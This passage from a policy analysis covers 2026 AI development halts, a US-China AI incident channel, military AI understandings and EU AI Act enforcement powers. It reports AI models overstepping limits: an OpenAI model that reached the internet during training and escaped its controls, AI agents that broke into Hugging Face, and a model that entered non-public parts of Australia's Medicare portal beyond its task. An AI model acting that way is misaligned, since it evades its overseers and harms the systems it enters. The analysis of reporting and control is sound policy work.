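| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models; outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Security criteria for each reassigned team | None known |
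| OpenAI, September | Model reached the internet during training | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | None known |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | OpenAI | Planned public release | Indefinite | Better balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour | None known |
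| Anthropic, November | No incident | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Amodei satisfied with safety progress | None known |

Only the restrictions on Astra followed directly from a stated capability threshold, although the Astra results also contributed to OpenAI's two-week pause. Most of the other halts followed accidents or staff concerns. The companies' written thresholds did not reliably predict when they would stop, and Anthropic did more than it had promised. Version 3.0 of its policy no longer committed it to pausing when it lacked a significant lead, yet in November it delayed a model while competitors were only months behind.

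Anthropic's six-week delay came within three weeks of its filing about the pace of research, but Amodei presented it as voluntary, not as a consequence of crossing the research-pace threshold. Another company could not have predicted the delay from reading Anthropic's policy. This should make outsiders more hopeful about Anthropic's intentions but less confident in its rules, because a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and a rival needs to know in advance whether it will stop or resume.

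The halts show that a company can stop one kind of work while the rest continues, then restart it within days or weeks. This answers the practical objection that a temporary pause would wreck a project. The halts are weaker evidence about pauses of several years, during which engineers would leave, chips would age and investors might withdraw their money. A halt of 11 days is too short for these problems to arise.

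#### Rivals did not stop together

Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed at a staff meeting in September whether to coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though agreement with competitors looked difficult. The companies signed a joint letter in favour of pacing AI development, but OpenAI decided on its own to pause later that month. Business Standard notes that the companies still have no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

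None of these halts seriously threatened the American lead over China either. If that lead is six months, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of it, and an 11-day delay about 6%. Given Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, Anthropic might respond very differently to a halt long enough for a Chinese laboratory to catch up.

Outsiders know about these halts because the companies announced them. A company that crossed a threshold, told nobody and carried on would not appear in the table, so the table probably makes companies look more cautious than they are.

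#### An order from the government

The US government forced one interruption in 2026. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

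The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed a binding order at once, even though it did not know the reason and had to cut off far more customers than the government had named. But the order restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training others. None of these cases shows what a company would do if a government ordered it to halt development while a rival abroad continued.

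## Evidence from governments: incident channels, talks and legal powers

The United States could restrict Anthropic's models by order because Anthropic is an American company. It can't give orders to a Chinese company, so it has to deal with the Chinese government. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

### From proposal to agreement in five days

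Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first US-China talks on AI under the Trump administration. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

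Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Late on 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that vastly exceed human abilities. The Chinese version followed on 26 September in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

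Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further round of talks and an incident channel. They differed on some details:

| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| The new term | The leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
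| Topics named later | Testing before release, human judgement, runaway agents, weapons in the hands of non-state groups | Preventing misuse, with a central role for the United Nations in AI governance |

The name could affect what the channel covers. An American official might apply an agreement on "super intelligence" only to the most advanced models, while a Chinese official might expect warnings about any AI system. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump said Xi seemed to like the new term, and that China neither confirmed nor denied this.

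Neither government appears to have published a signed agreement. Each released its own list of results, and China's Foreign Ministry titled its list *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, a few hours before the White House released its fact sheet. The fact sheet does not contradict them, because it is only the US government's summary of what the leaders agreed.

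The two governments probably moved quickly because they left the difficult details for later. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Agreeing to talk did not require either leader to slow down an AI project.

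### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent described his plans in a speech in New York on 10 November, which The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

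Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Washington, he had said much the same about human control. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel, a round of the dialogue or military decisions.

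The next day Bessent announced something more specific. He told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from the same interview:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
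- AI should not act autonomously in major military actions;
- nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These versions would set three different red lines. The first would bar a drone from choosing any target without a person taking part. The third would let an officer approve an operation in the morning and leave AI to choose all the targets that day. None of them defines "involved", which might mean making the decision, approving it or watching a screen.

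No written version of this understanding seems to be public. By contrast, the White House's published account of the November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden included their agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen, but that the White House did not respond to a request for more detail before publication. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, notes that the White House had not yet released its own account of the meeting.

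China may well agree with Bessent's description, since it fits Xi's general statement about human control. But a general statement would not settle which military systems the understanding covers, and the US armed forces are expanding their use of such systems. Frudd reports that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Even a clear understanding would restrict only how armies use AI, and would not limit what companies can build or specify a response if either side broke the rule.

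#### Did the promised dialogue meet?

There is no public sign that officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date for one as of 17 November. The Korea Times had taken the American promise of an exchange "by November" to mean the leaders' own meeting. If that is right, the leaders' hour-long conversation, which also covered trade and Taiwan, may have fulfilled the promise.

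The new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced this six days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments were willing to publicise the trade meeting, but they may also have held an AI session in private. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

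### What the channel still lacks

Berkowitz (2026) noted on 26 September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that there was still no public explanation of which incidents would count, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

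Without a threshold for alerts, each government can decide that an incident isn't serious enough to report. It has good reasons to do so, because a warning may embarrass one of its companies and reveal what that company's models can do. Early agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed similar discretion, but they listed some nuclear incidents that required a warning.

Staff matter because an alert about an AI agent may be highly technical. The recipient may need to know which model is involved, which addresses it is using and how to block it. A diplomat could pass on a warning but probably couldn't answer an engineer's questions. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each country would probably need technical staff dedicated to the channel. They could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

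The governments have not announced a deadline either. Bessent wants prompt warnings, but "prompt" could mean an hour or a week after the discovery. The model that escaped OpenAI's controls in September ran for two and a half hours after the monitoring system flagged it. An alert sent 72 hours after that flag would have been too late to help anyone block the model, though it could still have helped others understand what had happened.

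The recipient of a warning has no announced duty to reply or help. If an American company lost control of AI agents running on rented computers in China, the United States would need China to find and disconnect those computers, and a warning alone would not achieve that. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without a shared understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

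Finally, a government that sends no warning faces no agreed consequence. As with the Cold War warnings, this is a weakness mainly when a breach is deliberate.

The governments could test some of this before they agree on the rest. Each could send the other an unannounced practice alert and record how long the other side took to find someone who understood it. This would reveal missing staff or equipment without disclosing anything about a real model.

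### What should trigger a call?

Experts have suggested different triggers. Triolo thinks a likely one is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She would want both countries' leaders alerted quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

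The choice would make a large difference, as four examples show:

| Event | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Possible effect on national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a closed part of a government website but takes no personal records | Alert | Probably no alert | Unclear |
| Agents break into an AI company, as at Hugging Face | Alert | Depends on the damage | Arguable |
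| An AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Alert | Alert | Probably an alert |
| A test shows that a model can do most of the work of building its successor | No alert | No alert | Alert only if a test result counts as an incident |

The last column uses the trigger from Bessent's September proposal, the only one of the three that might cover the opening case, in which the new model has harmed nobody. The incident channel could therefore work as planned and still give no warning of recursive self-improvement.

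The US-China AI dialogue could fill this gap. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent as saying that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The governments could add a short list of test results that require a warning, such as a model escaping a secure test environment. They would still have to decide how much evidence they could share without helping the other side copy the work.

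### How far will rivals go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that current relations allow. According to VOA, he argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

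Others would also start small. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic first step is for each side to explain the risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Triolo believes a channel could remain useful during periods of tension, provided it protects sensitive information.

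Events in the weeks around Shenzhen suggest that the governments will talk while they compete. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China strongly objected and threatened countermeasures, HeadTopics reports, but Xi still met Trump three days later. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, though he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

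Suspicion could still make an alert less useful. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since American models carried out several break-ins in 2026. But it suggests that if China reported that one of its agents had escaped by accident, American officials might suspect that the attack was deliberate and the report was an excuse.

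These events are therefore good evidence that both governments accept the idea of warning each other. They are much weaker evidence that either would give a warning that harmed its own interests, and the agreements so far do not require either government to stop work after receiving a warning.

### The Medicare portal

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

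Neither account gives the date OpenAI discovered the access or the date it told the Australian government. Those dates matter more than the date of the access for judging OpenAI's response. The company needs better monitoring if it took two months to notice the access, but a reporting deadline if it noticed within a day and then took two months to report it.

Existing rules suggest what a deadline might look like. The state laws mentioned earlier allow 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules may not all apply to an incident like this one, but their time limits can serve as examples. Even if the access happened on the last day of June, a clock that started then would have required a report by these dates:

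| Time limit | Latest date for a report | Compared with Hugging Face's discovery of its own intrusion, about 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 3 July | About 11 days earlier |
| 5 days | 5 July | About 9 days earlier |
| 15 days | 15 July | About the same time |

Under either of the shorter limits, a government would have known before the Hugging Face discovery that an OpenAI model had gone beyond its task and entered a closed system. Officials could then have asked whether other test environments had the same weakness. It is impossible to say whether asking would have prevented the later attack, because they might have accepted a reassuring answer.

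But reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI had discovered the access only in August, a 72-hour limit would have changed nothing in July. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to keep logs and check them regularly. Each notification should also state when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when it first told a government, so that outsiders can see which stage caused the delay.

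The planned channel would not have helped Australia directly, because Australia is not part of it. If the same model had entered a Chinese government website, OpenAI would have had to warn the US government, which would then have had to warn Beijing. With 72 hours allowed for each step, the warning could have reached China as late as six days after the discovery. Under Kyle Chan's suggested threshold, China would probably have received no warning, because the access caused no known serious harm.

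### Powers already in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already has most of what the US-China channel lacks. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole European market. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office has staff to handle the notification, and the law requires companies to answer its requests.

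After that, the Commission can escalate:

| Step | Condition | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | It needs the information to assess whether the developer complies | Demand documents and answers by a set date |
| Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk | Demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts |
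| Require measures | The measures are necessary and appropriate; to order steps that reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern | Order the developer to comply with the law or reduce the risk |
| Restrict the market | The restriction is necessary and appropriate | Limit sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled |
| Fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, for example by refusing information or access | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

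The Commission does not have to complete every step before taking the next, and an independent scientific panel can speed up the process by alerting it to a risky model. Before demanding information, access or measures, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The developer has a reason to make a serious offer because the Commission can restrict the developer's sales if the talks fail.

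This is still a long way from an automatic response. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP brings extra duties but does not stop anything, and the Commission may act at each later step but does not have to, so the developer can carry on if officials do nothing. The maximum fine for a large company is also a modest 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. A market restriction is probably the stronger threat because it could cost far more.

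The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. By the end of November it appears not to have issued a fine or forced the withdrawal of a frontier model, since either would have been major news. Officials could have requested information without announcing it. The law shows that governments can agree on an escalation procedure in advance, but there is almost no evidence yet of how quickly the Commission would use the stronger steps or whether a leading company would resist.

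A ban on European sales would not stop an American company from using a new model internally. The European Commission could threaten the company's other products only if it had legal grounds to act against them. No company has yet had to choose between keeping its European customers and continuing a training run in the United States.
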